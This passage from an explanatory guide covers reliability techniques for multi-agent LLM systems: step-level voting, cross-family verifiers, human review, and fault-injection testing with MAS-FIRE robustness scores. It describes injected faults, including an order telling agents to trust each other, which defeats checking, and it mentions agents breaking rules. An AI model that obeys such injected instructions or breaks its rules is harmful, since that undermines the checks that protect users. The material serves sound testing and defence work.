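If the model gets each move right with probability $p = 0.99$, a million moves without voting would almost certainly include a mistake. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and requiring a lead of four gives 98.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues' model was right more than 99% of the time, so they used a lead of three, and they completed every move correctly.

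The method depends on conditions that this puzzle meets unusually well. The right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. If $p$ were 0.4, a lead of three would reduce the chance of a correct step to 23%. The steps must also be small, with answers that a program can compare exactly. The researchers gave every agent the strategy, so the agents only had to carry it out. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle.

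Errors in the votes also have to be independent. Some moves were much harder than others for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. The system discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because confused agents often produced these. Repairing badly formatted answers instead of discarding them led to more moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. In the bus report, voting would suit copying figures from a table, but not choosing which costs to include.

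### Other models and people

A verifier from a different model family is likely to share fewer blind spots with the workers, but it won't be fully independent of them, as the judges in *SynthAVE* showed. Meyerson and colleagues also recommend using more varied agents and rewording the question between votes, though their own run used one model and one prompt.

Human reviewers may know things that no agent does, such as how steep the town's roads are. But experts took an average of 27 minutes to label each failure in Who&When, so reviewers can't read everything. They are most useful just before an action that is hard to undo, and on decisions that belong to the users. They also need the original request and the sources, because most of what went wrong along the way isn't visible in a polished report.

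These are sensible remedies to try first:

| What went wrong | First remedy | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| An agent took a wrong fact from a source | A second source for that agent, then claim tracking | No independent source exists |
| Agents make random slips in small, exact steps | Voting on each step | All copies make the same slip |
| All agents share a wrong assumption | A test or outside evidence, or a verifier from another family | The test rests on the same assumption |
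| An agent misunderstood the task | A check against the original request, or a question to the user | The user doesn't know either |
| A handover lost information | Access to the original documents | Nobody notices that something is missing |
| An agent broke a rule | Fewer permissions, and a check of the action log | The job requires the same permissions |
| Agents repeat messages or go in circles | Ordinary code that removes duplicates and stops loops | Agents reword the message each time |

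### Testing the repair with injected faults

Causing faults on purpose, called *fault injection*, is a faster way to test a repair than waiting for the next failure. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) notes that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) defines 15 types of fault. Eight occur inside one agent, such as an invented fact, a lost memory or the wrong tool. Seven affect how agents work together, such as overlapping roles, contradictory instructions or a flood of repeated messages.

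They inject these in three ways. They change a prompt before the run, rewrite an agent's output before it reaches the next agent or a tool, or send messages to the wrong recipient or several times over. The *robustness score* is the share of tasks that the group still completes, out of those it completed without the fault. These are some of the scores for two systems:

| Fault | MetaGPT, a pipeline that writes code | Table-Critic, which criticises and revises its answers |
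|---|---|---|
| A plan that can't work | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Overlapping roles | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| Contradictory or vague instructions | At most 14% | 17–41% |
| An order to trust other agents | As low as 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |
| Repeated, looping or misdirected messages | Over 93% | Not tested |

Jia and colleagues conclude that loops of criticism and revision protect a group better than a straight pipeline. This is plausible, but the two systems also did different tasks, so the difference can't be attributed to the design alone. The result for message faults is clearer, because MetaGPT's ordinary code removes duplicate messages before any agent has to deal with them.

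Other scores are harder to interpret. When the researchers replaced "sort by revenue descending" with "organize the data appropriately", no agent could know what the user wanted, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the group handled the fault badly. GPT-5 may have scored low under the order to trust others because it obeys instructions more strictly than DeepSeek-V3 does. MetaGPT had solved all of the scored tasks before the fault was introduced but failed every one under the same order, so the changed prompt probably did more than switch off checking.

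Jia and colleagues also measure what happens during a run, which helps more with repairs. Suppose an operator injects a wrong price into 100 runs. The agents notice a problem in 60 runs, correct the price in 45 of those, and deliver a sound report in 30 of those 45. They miss the error in the other 40 runs, so the group needs a better check where data enters. In 15 runs, the agents correct the price but still deliver a bad report. This suggests that some agents kept using the old price, so the rerun step needs work too.

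The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) can inject faults into agents' messages, model calls and tool calls. It records the faulty run and a normal one in the same format, but a person still has to compare them. An operator can also use the normal runs to count false alarms.

In a 2025 risk analysis, the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommended testing multi-agent systems in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm. The operator of the bus agents could first rerun the charger failure and other old failures from saved states. The operator could then introduce new faults in a sandbox, including some modelled on mistakes the agents have made, because artificial ones may be too easy to catch. After that, the agents could write real reports, with the clerk checking every figure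 at first and a random sample later.
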